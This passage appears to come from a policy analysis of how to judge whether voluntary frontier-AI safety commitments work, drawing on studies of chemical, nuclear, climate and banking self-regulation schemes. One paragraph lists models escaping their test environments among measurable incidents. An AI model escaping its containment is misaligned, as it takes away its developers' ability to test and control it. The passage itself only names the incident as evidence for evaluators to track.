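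Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that when a few firms dominate an industry, almost all of them tend to join a scheme at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers could instead compare the issues a pledge covers with those it omits, within one company. If a pledge covers theft of model weights but not manipulation of users, and the company improves only on the first, the pledge may have helped. But the company may also have signed because it was about to improve its security anyway.

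A small industry can find it easier to police itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute this partly to the small number of companies, but also to regulation that limited competition and a government regulator that could act on the institute's findings. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Frontier developers are few, but they compete intensely, and no agency in the United States licenses their models.

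AI developers often make their promises directly to governments, which have more leverage than a trade association because they can award contracts, restrict exports or pass laws. Responsible Care, where companies were supposed to discipline their own competitors, is therefore weaker evidence about AI developers. Climate Challenge is a closer match because the US government was a party to it, and the late joiners still did little. Governments also change their minds, and the banking alliance shows that political pressure can push companies out of a commitment as well as into one.

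The rarity and severity of the harm is the hardest difference to deal with. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's higher estimate implies about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants outside the scheme. With almost 3,000 plants, a 69% fall can be detected. Twelve developers with the same accident rate would have about one accident every two years, or one every six years if a pledge reduced accidents by the same 69%. Even if the pledge did nothing, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of two years without an accident. An AI catastrophe would presumably be much rarer than that, so a quiet period after developers sign a commitment is almost no evidence of whether the commitment works.

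Evaluators would have to rely on events that happen more often, such as models escaping their test environments, attempted thefts of weights and failed safeguards. The new state laws on incident reporting may eventually provide data on some of these events, but only on those serious enough that the laws require developers to report them. A careful developer will detect more incidents than a careless one, so it may look worse at first.

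Other findings depend less on the industry. Signing a commitment that nobody checks is poor evidence of how a company behaves, and so is reporting on time if the host penalizes only lateness. The Global Compact study gives a reason to assess the steps a developer finds easy, such as writing a policy or joining a forum, separately from those it finds difficult, such as delaying a release. The certification results are a reason for caution about the 2026 Accord, because its auditors, like Responsible Care's, will examine a company's controls and need not measure the harm those controls are meant to prevent.
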